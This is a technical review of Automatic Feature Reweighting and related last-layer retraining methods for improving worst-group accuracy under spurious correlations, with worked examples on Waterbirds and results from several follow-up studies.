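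## Finding minority examples with a held-out reweighting split

Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) finds minority examples with an ordinary network, by checking its predictions on training data that it never trained on. Qiu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Split the training data into 80% for first-stage training and 20% for a *reweighting split*.
2. Train a network on the 80% with ERM until it converges.
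3. Run this network once on the reweighting split and record p, the probability it assigns to each example's correct label.
4. Give each example in the split a weight, which is larger the smaller p is.

AFR then refits the network's last layer on the weighted split.

The first stage is ordinary training, which on Waterbirds lasts 50 epochs with the default weight decay. Trying a different weighting only requires recalculating the weights from the stored values of p and refitting the last layer, so the whole search can use one first-stage network. The code that Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) released for *Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR)* uses the last 20% of the training data as the split. It randomly alters images during first-stage training but leaves those in the split unaltered, so a random crop can't cause a low p.

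Calculating p requires an example's label but not its group, so neither part of the data needs group labels. The two parts come from the same distribution and don't need balanced groups. In Waterbirds, about 5% of each part is minority examples. Deep feature reweighting, an earlier method by Kirichenko and colleagues, does require group labels, because it refits the last layer on held-out data with the same number of examples from each group. AFR needs group labels only on the validation set, to choose its settings.

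### Why held-out predictions keep the signal

Kumar points out that once a network has converged, its training loss no longer separates examples that follow the spurious correlation from those that don't. But what the network memorised about one gull in a forest doesn't help it classify another. On a new image, it can use only the patterns that carry over, including the background. At the test accuracy of Sagawa and colleagues' converged network, it would misclassify four or five of 11 new waterbirds on land.

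Self-influence compares p for an example after training with it and after training without it. Holding out a reweighting split gives the second value for a fifth of the data from a single training run, although the network is trained without all 959 held-out images, not just the one being measured.

A low p could still mean that the bird itself is hard to recognise. Fazla and Hashemi examined this using EL2N, a common measure of an example's difficulty, which equals √2·(1 − p) for two classes. They compared scores from networks trained on Waterbirds with and without the backgrounds, and found that the background changed an image's score considerably. An ordinary bird could therefore score higher than an unusual one because of its background. This is a defect when selecting a small and varied training set, as they wanted to do, but it is what makes p useful for AFR. However, they show it for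 only two images, and for scores computed during training, not on held-out data.

Ranking held-out examples by loss gives more direct evidence. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) did this with ordinary ERM networks on Waterbirds and CelebA in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*. The minority's share of the selected examples grew as they took fewer of the highest-loss examples.

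LaBonte and colleagues did the same on four datasets, and also ranked the examples by the losses of a network stopped at 10%, 20% or 50% of its training. They selected the 20, 100 or 500 examples with the highest loss, whichever number worked best, and counted how many came from the groups on which ERM does worst:

| Dataset | Worst groups' share of the held-out data | Share of those selected by the converged network | Share of those selected by the early-stopped network |
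|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| CelebA | 1% | 25% | 7% |
| CivilComments | 7% | 51% | 37% |
| MultiNLI | 2% | 4% | 20% |

On CelebA and CivilComments, the converged network found the worst groups better than the early-stopped one, so there was no need to stop training early when using held-out data. The comparison is rough because the number of selected examples could differ between the two networks. Waterbirds is of little use for this comparison because its held-out images came from the validation set, where backgrounds are balanced, and selecting up to 500 of only 600 images could hardly change that balance.

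MultiNLI is the exception. An ERM model misclassifies about 18% of its new sentence pairs, mostly because the task is hard. Based on the group accuracies Liu and colleagues report, the two small groups would make up less than 3% of those errors. Held-out error identifies minority examples only if the spurious feature causes a large share of the errors.

### From probabilities to weights

AFR gives example i in the reweighting split the weight

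μᵢ = β_yᵢ·exp(−γ·pᵢ) / Σⱼ β_yⱼ·exp(−γ·pⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole split, so that the weights add up to one.

The factor β_y is one divided by the number of examples labeled y in the split. A 20% split of Waterbirds has about 736 landbirds and 223 waterbirds, so a waterbird counts 3.3 times as much as a landbird with the same p.

The factor exp(−γp) gives more weight to badly predicted examples. An example with p = 0 has e^γ times the weight of one with p = 1 and the same label. With γ = 4.4, that ratio is about 81. For an uncertain prediction with p = 0.5, it is about nine.

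At γ = 0 the second factor is 1 for every example, and AFR reduces to ordinary training with balanced classes. Once γ is positive, the classes no longer have equal totals, because the class that the network predicts worse gains weight. As γ grows, the weight moves onto fewer and fewer examples. Qiu and colleagues measure this with the *effective sample size*:

N_eff = 1 / Σ μᵢ²

If all M examples have the same weight, 1/M, then N_eff = M. If ten examples share all the weight equally, N_eff = 10. When N_eff is small, the refitted last layer depends on a few examples, so it varies more from one split to another.

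On Waterbirds, the effective sample size drops steeply until γ is about 6 and then roughly levels off. It levels off because a converged network makes many of its mistakes with great confidence, and examples with p = 0.001 and p = 0.01 still have similar weights at γ = 30, the largest value in this experiment. As γ goes to infinity, all the weight would go to the single example with the smallest p.

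AFR computes the weights once and keeps them fixed while it refits the last layer. This avoids the problem that arose in JTT when the error set was updated too often.

### A worked example on Waterbirds

A fifth of the Waterbirds training set contains about 700 landbirds on land, 37 landbirds on water, 11 waterbirds on land and 211 waterbirds on water. Suppose the first-stage network is as accurate on them as Liu and colleagues' ERM network was on the test images:

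| Group | Images in the split | Accuracy | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 700 | 99.3% | 4.9 |
| Landbird on water | 37 | 73.3% | 9.8 |
| Waterbird on land | 11 | 72.6% | 3.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 211 | 96.3% | 7.8 |

The network misclassifies about 26 images, and about 13 of them are minority images. Minority images make up about half of the errors but 5% of the split. But the errors include only about 27% of the split's 48 minority images.

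To turn this into weights, suppose also that the network is always certain, with p = 1 for every image it classifies correctly and p = 0 for every other. At γ = 4.4, a correctly classified image then has a factor of e^(−4.4), or 0.0123, and a misclassified one has a factor of 1. For landbirds on water, the group's total before normalising is

(9.8 + 27 × 0.0123) / 736 = 0.0138

The totals for all four groups add up to 0.0926, so landbirds on water get 14.9% of the weight. The same calculation for other groups and values of γ gives:

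| γ | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Both minority groups | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% | 684 |
| 2 | 40.7% | 5.5% | 5.7% | 48.1% | 11.2% | 312 |
| 4.4 | 19.7% | 14.9% | 15.4% | 50.1% | 30.3% | 35 |
| Very large | 9.6% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 51.0% | 39.4% | 19 |

Balancing the classes (γ = 0) doubles the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2%, but the share of landbirds on water falls by about as much, so the minority's total share stays at 5%. With γ = 4.4, it rises to 30%. Most of that increase comes from landbirds on land, which lose more than half their weight because the classifier rarely misclassifies them. But this weighting reduces the effective sample size to 35 out of 959.

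At γ = 1, the minority's share would be only 7%. This is consistent with an experiment in which Qiu and colleagues fixed γ in advance and refitted the last layer for 100 steps. On Waterbirds, γ = 1 gave a worst-group accuracy of 72.3%, no better than ERM's 72.6%, while γ = 4 gave 84.4%.

The best γ depends on the dataset. In the same experiment on CelebA, γ = 2 gave 81.1%, while γ = 8 gave only 61.0%. They also describe AFR's performance on CelebA as almost constant over γ, but in that experiment they kept the step with the best worst-group validation accuracy, which probably hides the harm from a bad γ. On MultiNLI, they searched γ values from 100 to 100,000. At γ = 100, an example with p = 0.05 has less than 1% of the weight of one with p = 0, so only very confident mistakes have much influence.

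### Comparison with the reported weights

At γ = 4.4, Qiu and colleagues report these group totals for a real Waterbirds split:

| Group | Worked example | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 20% | 23% |
| Landbird on water | 15% | 15% |
| Waterbird on land | 15% | 31% |
| Waterbird on water | 50% | 31% |

(A caption in their paper misnames the minority groups, but the text and the list of group sizes make the order clear.) The minority's share is 46%, close to the 50% that perfect balance would give. The results for the two landbird groups nearly match the worked example. Nearly all of the difference is in how the waterbirds' weight is split between land and water.

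In the worked example, no value of γ could produce the reported weights, which give waterbirds on land half of their class's total. The network misclassifies about three waterbirds on land and eight on water, so even if the misclassified examples had all the weight, waterbirds on land would get only 28%.

One possible reason is that real probabilities aren't all 0 or 1. A network that relies on the background may be confidently wrong about a gull in a forest but only narrowly wrong about a gull at sea. If the eight misclassified waterbirds on water had p = 0.4 instead of 0 and nothing else changed, each would keep about a sixth of its weight. The two waterbird groups would then have 22% and 27% of the total. Correctly classified waterbirds on land can also gain weight if the network is unsure of them.

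The first-stage network could also have made different mistakes. The worked example uses accuracies from a network that Liu and colleagues trained on the whole training set and tuned for worst-group accuracy. AFR's network may well have done worse on waterbirds on land. Suppose it misclassified five waterbirds on land, three waterbirds on water, four landbirds on land and eight landbirds on water. Even with every p equal to 0 or 1, the weights would be 22%, 15%, 30% and 33%, almost the same as the reported ones.

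That is a difference of only a few images per group. In the worked example, each misclassified waterbird on land has nearly 5% of the total weight, and one more such error would raise the group's share by about four points. The group totals from a single split of Waterbirds therefore depend partly on chance.

### Finding individuals and balancing groups

The held-out network in the worked example is a mediocre detector of minority images. Half of the images it flags are majority images, and it misses almost three quarters of the minority images. JTT's error set on Waterbirds was about as precise, with 46% of it coming from the two minority groups, but it included about half of the minority images.

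AFR needs the groups to have similar total weights, but it doesn't need to find every minority image, because a few heavily weighted images can represent a whole group. In the worked example, the minority's share of the weight grows sixfold even though 35 of the 48 minority images have almost no weight. Misclassified majority images do limited harm because the majority groups need some weight too.

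Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, also conclude that the totals are what matters. In their experiments, refitting the last layer on held-out data improved on ERM when the groups were better balanced than in the training data, but not when their proportions were the same. They attribute AFR's improvement mainly to the balance that its weights create. Similarly, replacing the images in JTT's error set with random ones from the same groups made almost no difference.

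Which images get the weight can still matter. If three photographs represent all waterbirds on land, the last layer may fit features peculiar to those three. The network also had the highest error on these images, so they may not be typical of the group. Better balance comes with a smaller effective sample size, so the best γ is a compromise between balance and sample size.

### When can any weighting balance the groups?

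If a weight depends only on p, two images in the same class with the same p get the same weight. Minority images can therefore get half of their class's total weight only if, at some values of p, they are at least as common as majority images. In the worked example, this is true for landbirds, where about ten of the 15 errors are minority images, but not for waterbirds, where only three of the 11 errors are.

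Ghaznavi and colleagues derive a version of this condition for another way of using held-out losses. From each class they take the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest. If the first set is all minority and the second all majority, the combined set is perfectly balanced. They ask when some choice of the two tails, which can differ in size, gives a balanced set. They assume that the network's scores within a class are normally distributed in each group, with means μ_min and μ_maj and standard deviations σ_min and σ_maj. The minority makes up a fraction ε of the class.

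If σ_min is larger than σ_maj, suitable tails always exist, because far enough out the group with the wider spread outnumbers the other. If σ_maj is larger, one requirement is

ε ≥ 1/(1 + e^A), where A = (μ_maj − μ_min)² / (2(σ²_maj − σ²_min)) + log(σ_maj/σ_min)

e^A is the maximum, over all scores, of the ratio of the minority's density to the majority's. The inequality means that at some score the minority is at least as common as the majority, despite its smaller overall size. For a minority of 5% with σ_min = 1 and σ_maj = 1.2, this requires the two means to be at least 1.56 apart. The means tend to be further apart the more a network relies on the spurious feature, so this kind of balancing works best on the networks that rely on it most.

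### Does a learned weighting function do better?

The exponential is a somewhat arbitrary choice, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. To see how much better another function could do, they trained a small neural network f to produce the weights. It had two hidden layers of 128 units, and its inputs were the first-stage network's predicted probabilities and the correct label. A final step made the weights positive and scaled them to sum to one. They trained it to minimise

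(1/4) · Σ over groups g of |(total weight of g) − 1/4|

which is zero when all four groups have a quarter of the weight. Calculating this takes group labels for the whole split, so the learned function is a test of AFR's formula and not a replacement for it.

On both Waterbirds and CelebA, the logarithm of the learned weight fell roughly linearly as p increased, as it would for exp(−γp). On CelebA, the line for the rarer class was higher by a roughly constant amount, as it would be with a factor like β. It also had a different slope, which AFR could match only with a separate γ for each class. Qiu and colleagues decided against this because each additional setting requires more validation images with group labels. The learned function also failed to balance the groups on CelebA, so the exponential form is not the reason AFR failed there.

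The test is better evidence for that limit than for the shape of the curve. The objective depends only on the four totals, and where balance is possible, many functions of p achieve it. The network kept the weights positive by applying the softplus function, log(1 + e^z), to its internal output z. Softplus is close to e^z when z is well below zero, so if z changed at a steady rate with p, the curve could be nearly exponential whether or not that shape was best.

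They also tried two other formulas on Waterbirds, choosing γ separately for each:

| Factor in the weight | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| exp(−γp) | 90.4% ± 1.1 |
| (1 − p)^γ | 89.3% ± 1.9 |
| p^(−γ) | 89.1% ± 1.3 |

With three runs each, these differences could easily be due to chance. But as p approaches zero, p^(−γ) grows without limit, so a single very confident mistake can receive most of the weight. The exponential never exceeds e^γ times its smallest value, which is a practical reason to prefer it.

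### How much data to hold out

A larger reweighting split contains more minority examples but leaves fewer for the feature extractor. With 20% held out, the Waterbirds network trains on about 45 waterbirds on land instead of 56. Qiu and colleagues accept that its features may be slightly weaker as a result. They chose 20% because the last layer is small and can make do with less data. They then compared four ways of dividing the training set, by worst-group accuracy:

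| First stage : reweighting split | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 88.8% ± 1.0 | 80.9% ± 0.3 |
| 70 : 30 | 89.8% ± 1.1 | 84.2% ± 1.6 |
| 80 : 20 | 90.4% ± 1.1 | 82.0% ± 0.5 |
| 90 : 10 | 89.0% ± 2.7 | 82.7% ± 0.2 |

Accuracy varies little across divisions, and the best division differs between the datasets. Even setting aside half of the training data lowers accuracy on Waterbirds by less than two points, possibly because the feature extractor is pretrained on ImageNet and doesn't have to learn everything about birds from these images.

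The runs with only 10% held out vary most on Waterbirds, as expected, because such a split has only five or six images of waterbirds on land. If the network has a 27% chance of misclassifying each one, it has about a one-in-six chance of getting them all right, and then the group gets hardly any weight. With 20% held out, the chance of getting them all right is about 3%.

AFR would fail completely if the split had no minority examples. Qiu and colleagues consider a training set of 10,000 with a 5% minority, where a 20% split has 100 minority examples on average. They conclude that a split with fewer than ten is very unlikely. It is far less likely than they estimate, because the standard deviation is about 10 rather than their figure of around 30. But a minority of 5% can include a much smaller group. In Waterbirds, a random 20% split has 11 waterbirds on land on average, with a standard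 deviation of about three.

Holding data out can do more harm when the first-stage network needs all the available data. LaBonte and colleagues trained networks on 95% of the training data and refitted the last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. This is close to AFR with γ = 0. Worst-group accuracy was higher than with class-balanced ERM on all the data for CelebA (74.1% vs. 66.3%) and CivilComments (80.7% vs. 60.2%), nearly the same for Waterbirds, and lower for MultiNLI (64.4% vs. 67.4%).

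They suspect that the MultiNLI model had too little training data, since adding half of the validation set raised its worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. When they refitted the last layer on data the network had already trained on, the drop on MultiNLI disappeared, but so did the gains on CelebA and CivilComments. However, AFR improved on ERM on MultiNLI even with 20% of the data held out.

The held-out examples can also come from the validation set, which leaves the training data intact. Ghaznavi and colleagues and LaBonte and colleagues both used half of the validation set in their main experiments. But the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so using it makes the task much easier than it would be in practice. Hill and colleagues therefore held out 20% of the training data for Waterbirds and used half of the validation set for the other datasets.

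## Retraining the last layer on the weighted split, and why it works

AFR freezes the feature extractor after the first stage and trains a new last layer on the weighted split. This can work only if the features of an ordinary ERM network already contain enough information about the bird. The main evidence that they do comes from deep feature reweighting (DFR), the method that AFR builds on.

### What the features already contain

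Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the images. They tested each network on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey:

| Training data | Worst group, ordinary images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% matching backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching backgrounds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
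| 100% matching backgrounds | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The third network was trained without any minority images and misclassifies most new images from the worst group. But when the background is removed, it classifies the birds almost as well as a network trained on images of birds alone.

Retraining the last layer probably works because the networks' score for a whole image is close to the sum of their scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose a gull adds 2 to the waterbird score and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network classifies the image as a landbird, although its features identified the gull correctly. A last layer with smaller weights on the background features would get the image right.

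But much of what these networks represent about birds comes from pretraining. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the feature extractor from scratch on Waterbirds, a new last layer fitted on group-balanced data reached only 53.9% on the worst group. When they used ImageNet features without training the extractor on Waterbirds, it reached 88.7%. CelebA is better evidence that ERM itself learns the core feature, because a network trained from scratch on that dataset reached 85.0%.

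They also trained small networks from scratch on joined images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object below. The object determined the label. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could recover the harder object almost as well as a network trained on that object alone. At 100% agreement, the results were mixed. For digits joined to clothes or to vehicles, the features were no more useful than those of a network that had seen only the digits. The network may therefore need some minority examples to learn the core feature, even if it still misclassifies new ones.

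### Deep feature reweighting

DFR discards the trained network's last layer and fits a new one by logistic regression on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every group. In the main version, these data come from the validation set. For Waterbirds that means 532 images, 133 per group, while the network produces 2,048 features per image. To avoid overfitting, Kirichenko and colleagues penalise the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to exactly zero. Without this penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. They also repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the results.

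DFR can work even when the first network does very badly on its worst group. With one choice of weight decay, the network's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 24.1%, and DFR raised it to 88.0%. Retraining more of the network on the same small balanced set didn't help. Retraining only the last layer gave 93.1%, retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7%, and retraining every layer from scratch gave 35.6%.

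If ERM features are good enough, methods such as group DRO may succeed because they train a better last layer. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by applying DFR to networks trained in different ways. On Waterbirds, DFR raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. On each of the six datasets, no training method designed for robustness beat ERM by more than one or two points once both had a new last layer, and DFR barely improved the best group DRO networks.

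The same was true of weight decay on CelebA. Training without weight decay gave worst-group accuracy about five points below the best setting before DFR, but the highest of any setting after it. The strong regularisation that group DRO needs therefore seems to affect mainly how the last layer weights the features.

Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds to judge how well a method learns features. A newer network, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, reached 94.0% with DFR before any training on Waterbirds and 94.3% after it.

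### AFR's second stage

Where DFR relies on group labels for balance, AFR uses the weights μᵢ. Qiu and colleagues fit the last layer by minimising

L(φ) = Σᵢ μᵢ·ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; φ, ψ̂) + λ‖φ − φ̂‖²

where the sum runs over the split. Here φ stands for the last layer's parameters, φ̂ for their values at the end of the first stage, and ψ̂ for the fixed parameters of the feature extractor. Fitting starts from φ̂.

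AFR thus has two last layers on the same features. The old layer, φ̂, identifies the minority through its predictions, which determine the weights, and the new layer, φ, makes the final predictions. Because the weights depend only on φ̂, those on gulls in forests stay the same as φ improves on these examples.

The penalty λ‖φ − φ̂‖² limits how far the new layer can move from the old one. Qiu and colleagues include it to protect accuracy on the majority and to reduce overfitting to a small split. At the minimum,

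φ = φ̂ − (1/2λ)·Σᵢ μᵢ·∇ℓᵢ

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss with respect to φ. Each example moves the layer in proportion to its weight, and a very large λ brings back the ERM classifier.

The penalty also keeps the example weights from losing their effect. The Waterbirds split has 959 images with 2,048 features each, so a linear classifier can almost certainly fit every image. With λ = 0 and unlimited training, the last layer would then approach the maximum-margin solution whatever the weights were.

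In practice, training stops long before that. On Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues take 500 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and cap the gradient's length at 1, so the layer can move a distance of at most 5. They also keep the step with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. They tested the two safeguards by removing one at a time:

| Version of AFR | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
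|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% |
| No penalty | 90.1% | 81.3% | 71.1% |
| No early stopping | 89.9% | 80.0% | 71.1% |

Neither is essential, though the version without early stopping still ends after a fixed number of steps.

### Results on the five datasets

The table gives worst-group accuracy, followed by average accuracy. Unlike the other methods, Group DRO and DFR use group labels to fit the model.

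| Dataset | ERM | JTT | Correct-N-Contrast | AFR | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 / 97.3 | 86.7 / 93.3 | 88.5 / 90.9 | 90.4 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 47.2 / 95.6 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 88.8 / 89.9 | 82.0 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 / 82.4 | 72.6 / 78.6 | – | 73.4 / 81.4 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 / 92.6 | 69.3 / 91.1 | 68.9 / 81.7 | 68.7 / 89.8 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |
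| Chest X-ray | 4.4 / 95.3 | 52.3 / 64.2 | – | 56.0 / 70.1 | – | 59.8 / 64.2 |

AFR improves on ERM on every dataset, by 5.5 points on MultiNLI and up to 51.6 on the chest X-rays. Among the methods that fit without group labels, it has the best worst-group score on three datasets, but only its lead on Waterbirds is statistically clear. Qiu and colleagues report p-values of 0.022 on Waterbirds, 0.07 on MultiNLI and 0.10 on the chest X-rays. They took most of the other methods' scores from earlier papers, so the training settings differ. For instance, most of the ERM scores come from Liu and colleagues' tuned baseline, not from AFR's own first stage.

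AFR has higher average accuracy than JTT on every dataset except CivilComments. Its average accuracy is one to four points lower than ERM's on the first four datasets and 25 points lower on the chest X-rays.

The chest X-ray result is less impressive than the jump from 4.4% suggests. Random guessing would get 50% of each group right, and even DFR, which is given the group labels, gets only 59.8% on the worst group. Perhaps the features contain little about pneumonia beyond the source of the scan, or the labels are too noisy for any last layer to be much more accurate.

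The CivilComments scores here are for the version with 16 overlapping groups. LaBonte and colleagues use the four-group version and list 78.8% for DFR, compared with 70.1% in the table above.

AFR's clearest advantage is that it adds only 6% to ERM's training time, including the time to compute the split's features. Refitting the last layer often takes less than a minute, so Qiu and colleagues could search 165 combinations of γ and λ on Waterbirds.

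The group-labelled validation set for this search can be tiny. On Waterbirds, AFR came close to its best result with 0.5% of the usual validation set, about five images. DFR, which had to fit its last layer to those images, did worse than ERM. Five images are hardly enough to distinguish good settings from bad ones, so AFR probably succeeded because most settings in the range work. On CelebA, DFR overtook AFR as the number of labels grew.

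Qiu and colleagues also applied AFR to two datasets with no labelled spurious feature, to see whether it does harm when there may be nothing to correct. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the worst class went from 89.6% to 89.3%. On Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph node slides for detecting cancer, accuracy rose from 85.0% to 87.1% on slides from the hospitals in the training data and fell from 90.1% to 88.9% on slides from a new hospital.

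### Gains from a split as imbalanced as the training set

In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues improved results on CelebA and CivilComments by refitting the last layer on a held-out 5% of the training data, a gain they called a "free lunch". They had balanced the classes but not the groups, so within each class the groups were as unequal as before. Their results cast doubt on the idea that AFR works because its weights make the split more balanced. They also counted Waterbirds as a success, but their tables list its result as 77.4% in one place and 72.4% in another, against 72.6% for ERM.

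They left the cause open. Their other experiments already suggested that balance mattered, though. Here they refitted the last layer on half of the validation set, and gave ERM the same extra data:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (four groups) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| New last layer, no balancing | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
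| New last layer, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| New last layer, groups balanced | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Retraining the last layer without balancing the data lowered accuracy on every dataset except Waterbirds, whose validation set already has balanced backgrounds. Balancing the classes was enough for CivilComments, but CelebA and MultiNLI also needed balanced groups.

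A partly balanced set gives much of the benefit of a fully balanced one. LaBonte and colleagues started with 92 CelebA images from each group and replaced some of the blond men with blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 61.1% with about two blond men left, 78.2% with 23, and 88.7% with all 92. Averaged over the four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group examples produced two thirds of the total gain over ordinary ERM.

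### Neural collapse and maximum margin

In 2025, Hill and colleagues, including LaBonte, tried to explain the free lunch. Their first idea involved *neural collapse*, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to the class average. Most waterbirds in Waterbirds are pictured on water, so those images dominate the class average, and the last layer would learn to separate averages that mainly reflect the majority. Held-out examples don't collapse this way, so a last layer refitted on them might approach the maximum-margin boundary, which under some conditions is also the best boundary for the worst group.

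To look for collapse, they measured

NC₁ = (1/K)·tr(Σ_A·Σ_R†)

where K is the number of classes, Σ_A is the covariance of the features around their own class average, Σ_R is the covariance of the class averages around the overall average, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. With two classes, NC₁ simply compares the spread within classes to the distance between them, along the line that joins the two averages. It goes to zero if the features collapse.

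It did not go to zero on any of the four standard datasets, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. It dropped in the first few epochs, then stayed roughly level and within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data.

However, the measurement may have missed some collapse. For ResNet-50, Hill and colleagues used 2,048 features at each of 49 positions, or 100,352 numbers per image. The network averages over those positions before the last layer, so features could vary from place to place in the image and still collapse once averaged.

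The second half of the hypothesis was also poorly supported. A group's smallest margin on the held-out data was only weakly related to its test accuracy, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. The last layer was still far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps. This counts against the hypothesis, but it helps AFR, because AFR's weights would lose their effect if the last layer reached that solution.

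### Varying the group ratio

Hill and colleagues then tested balance directly by varying the *group ratio*, the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples. The ratio is naturally about 0.05 in Waterbirds, and they set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 in the training data and, separately, in the held-out data. They kept the amount of data in each stage constant and the classes equal in size, so only the mix of groups within each class changed. For comparison, they trained ERM networks on both parts of the data together.

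Retraining clearly improved on ERM only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data. When the ratio was lower, retraining made results worse. Refitting the last layer at a given ratio also gave accuracy close to that of training the whole network at that ratio. Results were similar with a small vision transformer on Waterbirds and CelebA. MultiNLI was a partial exception, because accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

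They also report correlations between worst-group accuracy with and without retraining. Averaged over the five held-out ratios, these are 0.93 for Waterbirds, 0.74 for CelebA, 0.997 for CivilComments and 0.80 for MultiNLI, though one of the five CelebA values is only 0.35. Each value comes from a single held-out ratio, so it seems to measure how the two accuracies move together as the *training* ratio changes. High correlations therefore show that the first stage matters too, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the held-out balance, for which the comparison of accuracy at different ratios is stronger evidence.

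With the datasets' natural group ratios and no class balancing, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or left it within one standard deviation of ERM's on all four. Hill and colleagues attribute the gain that LaBonte and colleagues reported to their baseline, which balanced the classes by drawing examples from rare classes more often. Training a whole network this way can badly reduce worst-group accuracy on CelebA or CivilComments. Retraining only the last layer avoids this damage, so it looked like an improvement. Compared with the best class-balanced ERM network, retraining usually achieved only similar accuracy. A few combinations on CelebA and CivilComments beat every ERM network by more than one standard deviation, and Hill and colleagues suggest that the particular examples in the held-out set may have helped.

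### What this means for AFR

Hill and colleagues argue from the weight formula that the held-out split gives AFR the signal it needs to find the minority, and that the weighting produces the gain. They did not run AFR themselves, but Qiu and colleagues' results on CelebA support the argument. With γ = 0, blond men get only about 3% of the total weight, too little for the last layer to fit them well. With γ = 4, blond women get so much weight that accuracy on women who are not blond drops sharply. When Qiu and colleagues used the true group labels to give all four groups equal weight, worst-group accuracy reached 86%, compared with AFR's 82.0%. The features and the split were the same, so the difference must come from the weights.

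Balance doesn't fully explain the improvement. LaBonte and colleagues adjusted the existing last layer on a random sample of at most 500 held-out CelebA images and got 80.2% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 73.7% for a new last layer fitted on the whole held-out set. Both methods balanced the classes, and a random sample has, on average, the same mix of groups as the whole set. The 80.2% result varied a lot between runs, so the difference could be luck. But they got a similar score, 84%, by selecting images on which two models disagreed, although only 2% of those images showed blond men.

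It also matters whether the network has already trained on the examples. Kirichenko and colleagues compared several sources of group-balanced data for DFR:

| Data for the new last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Training data, all seen before | 90.2% | 80.7% | 71.5% | 58.0% |
| Training data, minority not seen before | 89.9% | 89.0% | 73.0% | 66.5% |
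| Validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

On CivilComments, perfectly balanced groups brought almost no gain when the network had already fitted the examples. The amount of data can't be the reason, because on CelebA the balanced validation set gave a result almost eight points better than the balanced training set, even though it has only 182 images per group and the training set has 1,387.

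For the third row, Kirichenko and colleagues left the minority out of the first stage and used it only to fit the new last layer. The first network's accuracy on blond men was then only 21.7%, but the final classifier reached 89.0%, better than when the network had trained on them. Memorisation would explain this. If the features of a training image already encode its label through accidental details, a new last layer can fit that image without relying more on the hair. The images in AFR's split are new to the feature extractor, so their features resemble those of the test images, and the last layer has to use features that also work on test images.

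## Other signals: learned splits, cross-held-out mistakes and fragile predictions

AFR needs weights only for the fifth of the training data that it holds out. Training a whole network with group DRO or balanced sampling requires a group label for every training example, so several methods try to infer these labels from held-out errors or from other signs that a network relies on a shortcut.

### Searching for the split that generalises worst

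Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, look for the division of a dataset across which a classifier generalises worst. They use two models. The *Splitter* gives each labelled example a probability of going into the training part, and the *Predictor* is an ordinary classifier. Starting from a random split, they repeat three steps:

1. Train a new Predictor from scratch on the training part, keeping a third of it aside for early stopping.
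2. Test the Predictor on the other part.
3. Update the Splitter so that examples like those the Predictor got right move to the training part, while examples like those it got wrong stay in the test part.

They stop when the gap between the two parts no longer grows, usually within 50 rounds.

There are trivial ways to make a Predictor fail, such as giving it hardly any training data, or only waterbirds. Bao and Barzilay therefore minimise

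L_gap + KL(P(z) ‖ Bernoulli(0.75)) + KL(P(y | z = 1) ‖ P(y)) + KL(P(y | z = 0) ‖ P(y))

where z = 1 means that an example is in the training part and the KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. L_gap is the cross-entropy between the Splitter's probabilities and the Predictor's hits and misses on the test part. The second term keeps about three quarters of the data in the training part, and the last two keep the mix of labels similar in both parts.

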